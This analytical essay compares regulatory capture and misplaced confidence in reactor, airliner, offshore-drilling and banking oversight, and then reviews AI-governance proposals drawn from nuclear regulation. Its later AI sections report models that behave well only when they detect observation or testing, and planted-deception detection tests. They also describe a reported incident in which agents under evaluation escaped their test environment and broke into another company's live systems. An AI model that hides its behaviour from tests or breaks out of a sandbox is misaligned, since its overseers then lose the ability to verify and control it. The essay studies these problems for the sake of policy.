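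In March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a change that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speed. The company did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed. Hours after the approval, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA officials who agreed did not know about the change.

Boeing had a large financial incentive to keep pilot training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had ordered 200 and could buy 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing nearly $400 million on that contract alone.

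In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew which switches would cut power to the system, and they landed safely, but the captain did not mention the switches in his log. The next day another crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way the following March, killing 157.

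### Boeing employees who worked for the FAA

The FAA relied on delegated oversight for much of the checking, meaning that Boeing's own employees carried it out on the FAA's behalf. At least four of these employees knew about the ten-second simulator result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. One had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived "undue pressure".

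These employees were in a more awkward position than the auditors in Gujarat, who worked for separate firms. By contrast, the NRC's own staff review the applicant's calculations, as they did for the AP1000's shield building.

The committee's staff called the result regulatory capture. There is unusually direct evidence that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training. When colleagues raised the possibility in 2017, the 737's chief technical pilot wrote that "Boeing will not allow that to happen". But an official who approves something because the company hid the facts is not captured. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. This part of the case resembles Davis-Besse, where FirstEnergy misled the NRC about its reactor lid.

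The evidence of capture is stronger where FAA managers knew about a problem and sided with Boeing anyway. The committee describes them overruling their own specialists on lightning protection for the Boeing 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43 per cent of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

The Department of Transportation's inspector general found in February 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs. It also found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. These findings fit a weak regulator as well as a captured one.

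### Fifteen more crashes

The FAA's conduct after the first 737 MAX crash looks more like over-confidence than capture. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing corrected the software.

This was less reckless than it sounds. Suppose the FAA expected 4,000 aircraft to fly for 30 years each. Fifteen crashes would then be one in 8,000 aircraft-years. About 350 aircraft were flying that winter, so the chance of a crash over the next three months would have been:

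$$\frac{350 \times 0.25}{8000} \approx 1\%$$

The Boeing 737 MAX had already crashed once in roughly 175 aircraft-years. On that record alone, the chance of another crash was about 40 per cent. A single crash is weak evidence, and pilots had since received instructions, though the first bulletins did not mention MCAS by name. Even so, the FAA was relying on a calculation under which the first crash would have been extremely unlikely.

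### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX six minutes after take-off from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025), the four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing.

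Boeing workers had opened the plug the previous September to repair rivets. They did not complete the required paperwork, so nobody inspected the plug after it was closed. The NTSB, which investigates American transport accidents, also blamed the FAA for failing to make Boeing correct "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts.

The FAA limited MAX production to 38 a month after the blowout and had raised the limit to 47 by summer 2026. Funk (2026) reported in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* that the FAA decided in July 2026 to let Boeing again issue the final airworthiness certificates for all its new 737 MAX and 787 jets. The FAA had taken over those certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors had taken weekly turns issuing them and had reported similar findings.

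That comparison is useful but weaker than the surprise checks in Gujarat, because the two sets of inspectors looked at different aircraft and Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them. The decision also covers only whether each new aircraft matches the approved design, so it would not have caught the flaws in MCAS, which was part of that design.

The FAA still has other controls. It must audit a new 737 production line before Boeing can deliver aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*). A law passed in December 2020 requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the agency must approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf. But by mid-2026 the FAA had still not finished two of the inspector general's 14 recommendations, including one to update the rule on modified versions of old designs, under which it had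 certified the MAX.

### Why airliner calculations turn out right

Flying is extremely safe despite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites an estimate that a person who took one random airline flight a day would need 19,000 years to have an even chance of dying in a crash, or about one fatal crash in ten million flights.

Downer finds this puzzling because the FAA assesses aircraft in much the same way as the NRC assesses reactors. Any system whose failure could crash an airliner must fail less than once in a billion flight-hours. Testing one copy for that long would take over 114,000 years, so engineers test the parts and multiply their failure rates. Like reactor tests, these tests are incomplete. For example, to check that an engine can survive hitting birds, engineers fire freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, but experts still disagree about which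 birds to use, how many to fire and how fast.

Such calculations should therefore be unreliable, yet airliners perform about as well as predicted. Downer argues that regulators do not really depend on the calculations, because a new airliner is usually so similar to earlier models that regulators can predict its safety from those models' records.

Aviation's record is useful because manufacturers change their designs slowly. Military aircraft used computerised flight controls and new composite materials for decades before airliners adopted them, even though both saved fuel. Airliners also fly enough to reveal rare faults, and investigators study each crash closely. After several de Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s, investigators found that cracks had started at the corners of openings in the fuselage, a weakness that pressure tests had not revealed. Airliner windows have had rounded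 corners ever since.

The amount of flying makes an enormous difference. Regulators originally reached the one-in-a-billion figure by assuming that an aircraft has about a hundred critical systems, so all of them together should cause a crash less than once in ten million hours. By the rule used earlier for reactors, confirming this would take about

$$\frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30\text{ million flight-hours}$$

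without such a crash. The world's airlines fly that much in about five months. Confirming Westinghouse's figure for the AP1000 would take seven million reactor-years.

Downer uses Concorde to show what happens when an airliner departs from the usual design. The supersonic jet had new wings, new materials and a much higher cruising altitude. It crashed only once in 27 years, but the whole fleet made only about 50,000 flights. This record supports Downer, but not conclusively, because even an aircraft that crashes on average once in a million flights would have a 5 per cent chance of at least one crash in 50,000 flights.

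The MAX partly supports Downer's argument, because MCAS was a new use of software with no record in airline service, and it contributed to two crashes in roughly a million flight-hours. That is about 2,000 times the rate the FAA allows for a critical system, though Boeing had not classified MCAS as one. The MAX also complicates the argument, because it was officially a modest update of a very familiar aircraft. Regulators are right to trust small changes, but that trust gives companies a reason to present large changes as small ones.

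Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, argues that rules cannot fully separate light modifications from larger ones, because nobody can define exactly what counts as light, so the people who run an aircraft manufacturer have to care about the difference. Aviation's safety record therefore depends partly on habits that a regulator cannot enforce, and Downer suspects that Boeing has been losing them.

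### What reactors would need

All the world's power reactors have run for a total of about 160 million hours, which airlines fly in roughly two years. Reactors also vary more than airliners, because they belong to several basic types and generations, and builders adapt each plant to local hazards such as earthquakes and floods. A lesson from one reactor may therefore not apply to another. Experts said this after Chernobyl and Fukushima, but Downer points out that, by the same reasoning, years without an accident at one kind of reactor are not evidence that another kind is safe.

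France chose to build most of its reactors to a few standard designs, and its operator learned to run them efficiently much sooner than American utilities did. In late 2021 inspectors found cracks in the pipes of one French reactor, and the operator checked and repaired others like it before any of them had an accident. Standardisation therefore helps engineers learn, but it also means one flaw can shut down much of a country's electricity supply.

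Even if 400 identical reactors ran for 20 years without a core melt, the result would show only that the core-melt rate was probably below 1 in 2,700 reactor-years. Downer therefore recommends paying more attention to the consequences of an accident, including how many reactors share a site and whether people could evacuate. That advice holds even if the risk calculations are better than Downer thinks.

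### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

The US offshore drilling regulator had a conflict of interest much like the old AEC's. From 1982 the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars from them and regulated their safety.

On 20 April 2010, gas and oil burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and set fire to the *Deepwater Horizon* drilling rig. Eleven workers died, and the well leaked for 87 days. Less than three weeks earlier, President Obama had said that modern oil rigs generally do not cause spills.

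The national commission appointed by Obama reported in *Deep Water* (2011) that the cement at the bottom of the well had not sealed it. The crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure inside the well and checking whether anything flowed in. The readings showed that the seal was leaking, but the crew accepted a mistaken explanation for them. The MMS had no rule requiring this test or specifying how to interpret it. A few days before the blowout, BP had asked permission to set a cement plug much deeper than usual, and an MMS official approved the request in less than 90 minutes.

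The commission blamed poor management by BP and its contractors, Halliburton and Transocean, and called the root causes systemic. Many of the risky decisions had saved time and money. The commission also found that the MMS lacked the staff, money and expertise to regulate deep-water drilling. The agency had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. In 1991 it proposed requiring companies to run formal safety-management programmes, but the industry resisted, and the programmes were still voluntary in 2010.

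In December 2009, four months before the *Deepwater Horizon* blowout, another Transocean rig had a very similar near miss in the North Sea. Gas and oil entered a well after the crew had tested its seal, and the crew shut the well just in time. Transocean prepared a warning, but the commission found no sign that it reached the *Deepwater Horizon*, just as the lesson of Davis-Besse's stuck valve never reached Three Mile Island.

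BP's plan for cleaning up a spill in the Gulf of Mexico was close to what Lee Clarke calls a fantasy document. The Minerals Management Service approved it even though it listed walruses among the local wildlife and named an expert who had died years before.

The resistance to safety-management rules is good evidence of industry influence, and some MMS inspectors had accepted gifts from oil companies. But the political scientist Christopher Carrigan, writing in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 book, doubts that capture is a sufficient explanation. Presidents and Congress had wanted more domestic oil and the revenue it brought, so in hurrying permits along, MMS might have been obeying elected politicians rather than BP.

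In October 2010 the US government moved the offshore drilling regulator's revenue collection to a separate office. A year later it split the rest of the agency into one bureau for leasing and another for safety. Both still answered to the Secretary of the Interior, although the commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill had wanted the safety regulator to be more independent. The commission also urged oil companies to set up their own inspectorate, modelled on the nuclear industry's INPO. The companies put it under the American Petroleum Institute, their main lobby group, despite the commission's warning not to.

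Britain had separated the two jobs nearly twenty years earlier. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, the government took offshore safety away from its energy department and began to require a safety case for each installation. A safety case is a structured written argument, with evidence, that the installation is safe enough for its particular use. From 2004 to 2009, workers in American waters died at more than four times the rate per hour worked of those in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both places under different regulators, so this comparison is better evidence for separation than any single disaster, though differences in the work and in reporting may explain part of the gap.

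### Banks and reactors side by side

In *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, the economists Taylor and Wolak (2012) judged that American nuclear power had a better recent safety record than American finance. Their reason was that nuclear power had no major accident after Three Mile Island, while finance had the 2008 crisis.

Taylor and Wolak's clearest case of capture is Fannie Mae, a private company with government backing that bought and guaranteed mortgages. Drawing on a book by Gretchen Morgenson and Joshua Rosner, they describe how it found jobs for politicians' relatives, paid economists to write that it posed little risk, and persuaded officials to have critical reports rewritten. A 1996 government study found that federal support was adding $2 billion to its profits. Taylor and Wolak suspect that something similar happened between Wall Street banks and the Federal Reserve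 Bank of New York, but admit nobody has found the same kind of hard evidence.

They argue that nuclear companies behaved better than banks partly because one company's recklessness could destroy the others' business, and the industry set up INPO in response. Banks face less of this risk because governments cannot do without them, whereas utilities can make electricity in other ways. Where regulators set the price of electricity, nuclear owners also gained little by taking risks, while banks could make enormous profits from them.

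The last reason has weakened as more plants sell power at market prices. Running a reactor costs about $15 per megawatt-hour. The usual price of power in 2012 was around $55, but in Texas it had reached $3,000 in the summer of 2011. At that price a 1,000-megawatt reactor would make nearly $3 million an hour, about as much as it normally made in three days. Taylor and Wolak worry that an owner might then keep running an ageing plant that ought to shut down. Their concern is reasonable, but Catherine Hausman found no decline in safety at plants sold into these markets.

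The shared fate of nuclear companies is a convincing explanation for a better safety record, but it is less certain that their record is better. American reactors ran for about 3,300 reactor-years between Three Mile Island and the end of 2011. At Rose and Sweeting's historical rate, there was a 41 per cent chance of no core melt in that time. Taylor and Wolak leave out the corroded reactor lid at Davis-Besse. A comparison of the same industries in Japan would have had the opposite result, because its banks survived the 2008 financial crisis fairly well and three of its reactors melted down in 2011.

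Financial risk calculations have also underestimated common-cause failures. Standard & Poor's gave its highest rating to many bundles of mortgage debt, which implied a 0.12 per cent chance of default within five years. About 28 per cent of them defaulted, more than 200 times the implied rate, as Nate Silver recounts in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). The models had treated defaults in different places as largely independent, but a national fall in house prices caused them together, just as a single tsunami disabled Fukushima's generators.

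### What the industries share

| | Nuclear power | Airliners | Offshore drilling in 2010 | Large banks in 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the safety analysis | Vendor or utility | Manufacturer | Oil company and contractors | The bank, often using its own models |
| Who checks it | Regulator's staff and outside advisers | Regulator's staff and the manufacturer's own employees | A small staff, sometimes within hours | Several agencies with overlapping duties |
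| How often it fails | One core melt in roughly 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years | About one fatal crash in ten million flights on the safest airlines | Several losses of well control a year in the Gulf, rarely a disaster | Single banks often, the whole system every few decades |
| How fast errors come to light | Often decades | Months or a few years | Often quickly, but crews may not share the lesson | Slowly while prices rise, then all at once |

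All these cases are included because something went badly wrong, so the comparison has the same weakness as Turner's inquiries. Missed warnings and friendly regulators may be just as common in industries that nobody has investigated.

The FAA's history shows that it can be misleading to blame regulatory failure on ties to industry promotion, which the AEC, the MMS and Japan's old regulator all had. The FAA had a legal duty to promote aviation from 1958 to 1996, and flying became far safer in those years. Congress removed the duty two decades before the FAA certified the MAX. Fannie Mae's safety regulator had no duty to promote the company, yet Fannie Mae still got its way. Separating regulation from promotion is probably sensible, as the North Sea figures suggest, but it is not enough to prevent capture and may not always be necessary for safety.

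The most consistent pattern is that someone in the industry knew about the danger before the regulator did. Babcock & Wilcox had an engineer's memo, TEPCO had an estimate of a 15.7-metre tsunami, Boeing had a simulator result, and Transocean had a near miss in the North Sea. Although these cases were selected because they were disasters, they show that even a completely independent regulator can miss the most important evidence if it reads only what companies choose to submit.

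Nuclear power differs mainly in how long a mistake can go unnoticed. A serious flaw in an airliner will probably cause an accident or a near miss within a few years. Suppose twenty reactors share a flaw that melts a core once in 3,000 reactor-years, a rate more than three times the NRC's benchmark. There would still be a 67 per cent chance that none of them melted down in sixty years of operation, and if none did, their regulator would have every reason to think the design was safe.

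## What scholars take from nuclear regulation for AI

Scholars of AI governance have drawn on nuclear history for about a decade. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works. Hatz searched academic databases, preprints and the web for English-language works that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, then followed up their references. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI or barely engaged with a nuclear case.

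Hatz sorts comparisons between nuclear technology and AI by the problem they address: the early years of a powerful technology, international security, treaties and international bodies, and safety regulation within one country. In the first three groups, authors often use nuclear history as a warning. Several discuss the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Others doubt that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would work, partly because the agency has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

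Hatz finds the group on domestic safety regulation "quite optimistic" about building on "proven frameworks", which is surprising because reactor regulation has had at least as many failures as nuclear diplomacy. The search may partly explain this, since the terms Hatz lists, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", would find papers about failed treaties more easily than papers about Davis-Besse.

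### What the optimistic works leave out

Hatz discusses seven works in the domestic-safety group. Trout (2024) calls nuclear power a "successful precedent" in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* and does not mention capture. Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) do not mention it in *Affirmative safety* either, although they quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the space shuttle's earlier safe flights did not guarantee that the next one would be safe. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) cite the Gujarat experiment in *Public vs Private Bodies* and expect an auditor to be lenient towards a company that can decide whether to rehire it, but they leave regulatory capture to future research. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe how over-confidence can arise inside a company in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. Leaders will underestimate the risk if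 managers at every level have a reason to pass on good news.

Some writers on AI also trust nuclear risk figures more than the NRC does. Wasil and colleagues write that reactor designs must show a core damage frequency below 1 in 10,000 a year, and *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) makes much the same claim. The NRC's commissioners refused to make this benchmark a licensing requirement in 1990. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) cites an upper bound from the Rasmussen study of 3,000 early deaths and up to 60,000 later cancer deaths in a reactor disaster. Ortega does not mention that the NRC stopped relying on the study's estimate of overall risk in 1979.

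Miotti and Wasil's *Taking control* (2023) misstates the NRC's goal for cancer risk. The goal is that a reactor should raise nearby people's existing risk of dying of cancer by no more than 0.1 per cent. About 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, so the limit is about 2 in a million a year. *Taking control* describes it as a 0.1 per cent chance that the reactor raises cancer risk at all, which would put no limit on the size of the increase. A footnote in *Affirmative safety*, published a year later, states the goal correctly.

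These slips barely weaken the proposals, since one can ask AI companies to prove their products safe without citing the NRC. But the slips give the impression that nuclear regulators know how to measure very small risks, and an AI regulator that believed this would start out over-confident.

### Proof before deployment

Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to bear the burden of proof. Before developing or deploying a high-risk system, a company would have to show that the chance of each kind of catastrophe was below a limit set by a regulator. Their example limits include 1 in 100,000 each for a disaster involving AI-enabled biological weapons and a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock. In the dispute over the AP1000's shield building, such a rule would have put the burden of proof on Westinghouse instead of John Ma.

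Wasil and colleagues do not say whether their limit of a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster applies to each year or to each AI system. If it applies to each system and companies release 20 a year, it would allow a yearly risk of about 1 in 5,000. Nobody could check either version against experience, because confirming a rate of 1 in 100,000 a year would take about 300,000 years without a disaster. A company would have to calculate the risk, and the regulator would have to judge the calculation, as with a reactor.

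They suggest three kinds of evidence: how a system behaves in tests, what is going on inside it, and how the developer built it. One of their tests for the inside of a system is better than anything available for reactors. Somebody trains a set of AI models, some of which follow instructions only when they seem to be under observation, and the developer has to pick these out using tools that examine the models' internal workings. It is the AI equivalent of planting errors in a safety analysis. A perfect score on ten planted models would still be compatible with missing about a quarter of such models, since

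$$0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$$

With a hundred planted models, the same calculation gives about 3 per cent. The bigger worry is that planted deception may be easier to find than deception that arises by accident in training.

Campos and colleagues try to connect risk limits to things a company can measure. The company first sets a risk tolerance, ideally one chosen by a regulator. It then picks a warning sign, such as a test score, and the safeguards it must have in place once a model reaches that score. In their hypothetical example, once a model solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test called Cybench, the company must meet a set level of security to keep the chance of $500 million in damage below 1 per cent a year. If the company cannot provide the safeguards, it must stop development.

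Fixing the rule in advance is sensible, because it is harder to move a deadline quietly, as happened at Davis-Besse, if everyone knows what was supposed to trigger it. The weak part is the link between the test score and the damage. Campos and colleagues would get it by asking experts about each step of an attack, and concede in a footnote that establishing such links is still challenging. Suppose an attack has five steps and the experts put the probability of each at half its true value. The product is then too low by a factor of

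$$2^5 = 32$$

An official risk of 1 per cent a year would really be 32 per cent. Experts on Cooke's panels gave ranges about half as wide as they should have been, so errors of this size would not be surprising. Some experts would err in the other direction, but experts who share an outlook may all err the same way.

### Safety cases and incident reports

A developer could submit a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Britain requires for oil platforms, instead of a single number. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* would require one before a government-backed AI project passed each of several thresholds. Ortega proposes a version for threats to national security and shows how it might work for hacking. The main claim is that a system poses no unacceptable cyber threat. It depends on narrower claims, such as that the system cannot help a technically skilled person without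 security training find and exploit a software flaw. Test results have to support each narrower claim.

A safety case makes a company's reasoning easier to challenge, because a critic can point to the exact claim that fails. But the company decides what the case covers, and reviewers may not notice what is missing. When Fischhoff and colleagues removed several major branches from fault trees, which are diagrams of the ways a system can fail, people reading them barely noticed. Reviewers of an AI safety case could just as easily overlook a kind of attack that the company had left out.

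*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* acknowledges that watertight safety cases for very advanced models may be impossible before anybody has trained such a model. If so, a strict rule requiring a watertight case would forbid the training. The likely alternative is that the board or regulator accepts a weaker case because the project has to go on, much as the NRC needed a plan for evacuating Long Island.

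Ortega's best idea is to define an incident as "any event which weakens a claim made in a national security case". The company must report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it. A government agency could then investigate and order changes at every relevant company. Under this rule, TEPCO would have had to report its 15.7-metre tsunami estimate in 2008. The agency's power to order changes at other companies would also have helped with Babcock & Wilcox's stuck valve.

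The company would still decide what counts as weakening a claim. TEPCO called its estimates "trial calculations", and an AI company could describe an unfavorable test result the same way. A danger not covered in the safety case is also easy to overlook, because it weakens only the most general claim.

### Who would do the checking

*When code isn't law* (Judge, Nitzberg and Russell, 2025) argues for keeping the model of a single expert agency, which it says succeeded in aviation and nuclear power. According to the abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *When Code Isn't Law* (2024), the agency would probably need power to license systems, demand information about how companies train them and intervene quickly. It is fair to call airliner safety a success, but whether reactor safety is one depends on which country and which accidents one counts. The NRC, which scholars held up as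 a model in 2024, had lost much of its independence by 2026. Guerra and Khlaaf point out that officials justified this partly by citing an AI race.

Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes to work out which checks government should carry out itself. They found that public bodies do more of the auditing when a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and claims are expensive to verify. They therefore recommend that government carry out the most dangerous and intrusive tests of AI models, and that private auditors under public supervision check security and management. A country like the United States would need hundreds of staff for this.

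Their study describes who does the auditing but does not measure whether the auditing works. It lists aviation as a field where public bodies are heavily involved at every step, but Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. Its nuclear example covers cybersecurity at power plants but not the safety analysis of the reactor. One of their suggestions, a joint testing team that could include "senior representatives from the AI Lab itself", would give government staff access to expertise they lack. It would also make cultural capture more likely, because officials and company staff who work side by side can come to worry about the same things.

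Writers on AI auditing in general are more alert to capture than those who draw on nuclear power. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) warns that companies can undermine an audit by choosing what to disclose, especially while standards are unclear. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) recommends that a regulator choose the auditors or that a central fund pay them, as in Gujarat. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds public registers of conflicts of interest and a waiting period before auditors can join a company they have audited. Von Knebel's policy brief *Bridging the Expertise Gap* reminds AI regulators that Boeing lobbied for the right to certify its own aircraft.

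These safeguards should make auditors more willing to report what they find, but they would do less to reduce sincere bias. In the experiments by Moore and colleagues, even agents paid a flat fee leaned towards their clients.

### Insurance and the price of an unknown risk

Trout would make AI developers liable for catastrophes, up to a limit, whether or not they were at fault, and require them to buy insurance. Nobody else would be liable, as with American reactors. Companies would pay for the risk every year through their premiums. Without insurance, a company could ignore any damage beyond what would bankrupt it, and the most successful companies might be those that had most underestimated the risk.

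Trout also expects insurers to act like regulators by inspecting companies and paying for safety research. He relies on the example of INPO, but does not mention that its inspectors missed the hole at Davis-Besse.

Insurers would have to set a price without a record of AI catastrophes. Trout doubts that a limit above $200 billion would make companies more careful. At that limit, the expected cost is $200 million a year if the annual chance of such a loss is 1 in 1,000. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected cost is $2 million, which a large AI company would hardly notice. Trout thinks insurers would model the causes of accidents, as nuclear insurers do, but any error in the model would also affect the premium. Unlike most regulators, though, insurers lose money if they are too optimistic.

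In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that the American cap on nuclear liability limits compensation but not the harm itself. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which AI incidents an insurance policy would cover.

Kierans and colleagues also warn that formal compliance can hide "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, a lesson the optimistic works mostly miss. They cite research that found this in a study of Japan's regulators before Fukushima, and they fear the same at AI companies that use their strongest systems internally, out of regulators' sight. They propose better documentation, including templates that show a company is facing its risks. Templates are a slightly odd remedy, since Japan's problem was treating safety as a set of assignments to complete. They would help most if outsiders could read the documents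 and object.

### How an AI system differs from a reactor

All these proposals assume that AI is enough like a reactor for the same methods to work. The most serious difference is that nobody has a settled theory of how AI systems fail. An engineer can calculate how much heat a shut-down reactor gives off and how much water it needs. Developers train a modern AI model on data instead of specifying its behaviour, and Judge and colleagues say that such systems therefore cannot be directly analysed or audited against regulations. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence. "Core damage" clearly defines failure for a reactor, but a general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent, and people use it for things its developer never thought of.

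An AI model can also become more capable after testing if someone gives it new tools or better instructions, whereas the AP1000 stayed much the same reactor through years of review. Campos and colleagues give the example of models that can read very long documents. Such a model might learn something dangerous from a document during use, even if its training data contained nothing of the kind. A safety case could therefore go out of date without anyone changing the model.

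*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that nuclear power and aviation built their standards on decades of operation. AI's record is much shorter, but hundreds of millions of people use these systems, so a fault that appears once in a million conversations will come to light within days. Ordinary use therefore exposes common faults in AI, as it does in airliners. It reveals much less about rare disasters, as with reactors, and AI is in one way worse because some of the worst dangers involve people who want to cause harm. Unlike a tsunami striking a nuclear plant, an attacker will keep looking for the one request that gets past a safeguard, so a long record of ordinary use is little evidence that the safeguard will hold.

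Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that knowledge of the most advanced AI accumulates inside the companies that build it, and that outsiders fall further behind every year. The AEC, by contrast, had its own laboratories, whose researchers could challenge the agency's claims about emergency cooling. An AI regulator would depend on companies for information even more than the NRC does.

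AI models are easier to test than nuclear reactors. A tester can run a model 300,000 times, and a second team can repeat the work on an identical copy, but nobody can run repeated meltdowns to see how often a reactor's containment holds. The Gujarat method of surprise re-checks is therefore much easier to apply to AI than to estimates of core damage frequency. A regulator could choose test questions the company had never seen and compare its own results with the company's.

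Cheap tests have limits too. Wasil and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test, so 300,000 good results may show only how a model behaves when it detects a test. Testing can also be dangerous. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on an incident of July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into another company's live systems. Every copy of a model has the same flaws, so a million copies can fail from a common cause. The developer can often correct them all at once, but not if it has published the model for anyone to download, because it cannot get those copies back.

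### Perrow and Vaughan applied to AI

Sociologists' theories of accidents may transfer to AI better than the NRC's procedures, because the theories are about organisations. The computer scientist Dietterich was early to apply them. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), he drew on Perrow and the Berkeley group to argue that in dangerous uses, an AI system and the people around it must together work as a high-reliability organisation. Several papers took up the subject again in 2026.

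Barkett and colleagues apply Vaughan's normalisation of deviance to the leading AI companies, using *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX as cases. They think the companies show pressure to release products, reassurance from past success, information that gets stuck inside the organisation, and erosion of independent oversight. Each release that passes without a catastrophe makes it harder to demand stricter tests for the next, even though the next system is more capable and the past record is weaker evidence of its safety.

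The scholars' argument is strongest on past success and weakest on oversight. The FAA had decades of independence to lose, but AI oversight, which they themselves call embryonic, is too new to erode in the same way. Their cases are also all disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends badly. They also say their evidence fits a second explanation, that companies revise their safety policies because they are learning.

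They propose tracking successive versions of those policies to distinguish learning from the normalisation of deviance. If companies are learning, changes should come after new information about safety, but if they are normalising deviance, changes should loosen the rules and come after competitors' releases. This is a better test than most writers on capture have offered for nuclear regulators, and the policies are public. However, a competitor's release is often new safety information too, because it shows what the technology can do, which makes the test harder to apply.

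Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is too new for existing safety science. They say people knew about the hazards behind most famous disasters but failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. Their AI example is software that American hospitals used to identify patients who needed extra care. It predicted how ill people were from what their care had cost, and because less money is spent on Black patients with the same conditions, it underestimated their needs. The developers missed this even though they had worried about bias.

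That example fits poorly with the paper's main claim, since the developers did not know about the hazard that mattered. The paper also uses Perrow to argue that designers would usually have removed a failure if they had foreseen it. Known and unknown hazards both cause accidents, but protecting people who report problems helps with the known ones, while the unknown ones call for simplifying the system or limiting how large an accident can be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more careful with Perrow, and says that anyone who applies his theory to a particular use of AI has to explain which interactions could cause the failure.

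Applications of Downer's work to AI are harder to find, but his account of aviation is worrying when applied to AI. Downer argues that slow, cautious change makes a very low accident rate believable. AI companies give this up because they compete by changing their products quickly.

### Objections to borrowing from nuclear regulation

Hatz lists many critics who think the comparison fails. They object that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses throughout the economy, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development and that people disagree about the danger. Most of them have nuclear weapons or the International Atomic Energy Agency in mind. Kierans and colleagues reply that power stations are a better comparison than bombs, because nuclear power, like AI, is a useful technology that might cause catastrophic accidents. Hatz argues that even when the match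 is poor, we can learn about AI by working out why a nuclear policy would fail for it.

Kroll and colleagues accept the comparison with Chernobyl and *Challenger* but refuse to discuss risks from hypothetical future AI, because they think doing so distracts from the systems people use now. That is reasonable for a study of hospital software, but as a general rule it would have excluded the TEPCO engineers' work on a tsunami that nobody had recorded.

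Others fear that strict rules would hold AI back. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, wants governments to apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety while they gather evidence, and warns against "premature, prescriptive mandates". Waiting may give governments better information before they commit to costly rules. The think tank does not discuss reactors, but nuclear history gives its position some support. Rules written for large water-cooled reactors fit newer designs badly, and an AI rule written around today's systems could become outdated much faster.

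The think tank's argument for waiting for evidence is weaker where the harm cannot be undone, and it depends on that evidence reaching the government. TEPCO kept its tsunami estimate from the regulator for almost three years, and a government that waited for AI companies to volunteer bad news might wait as long. Ortega's 24-hour reporting rule would produce much of the evidence without delaying any product before something had gone wrong.

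## Evidence of capture and over-confidence in AI oversight

There is some direct evidence on whether AI companies are over-confident, because they publish some unfavorable findings about their own models and outside evaluators have begun to check their claims about the risks. Evidence of capture is thinner, partly because the United States has no dedicated AI regulator.

### Anthropic's claim that the risk was low

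Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, regularly reports on the dangers they pose. Part of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, deals with misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low.

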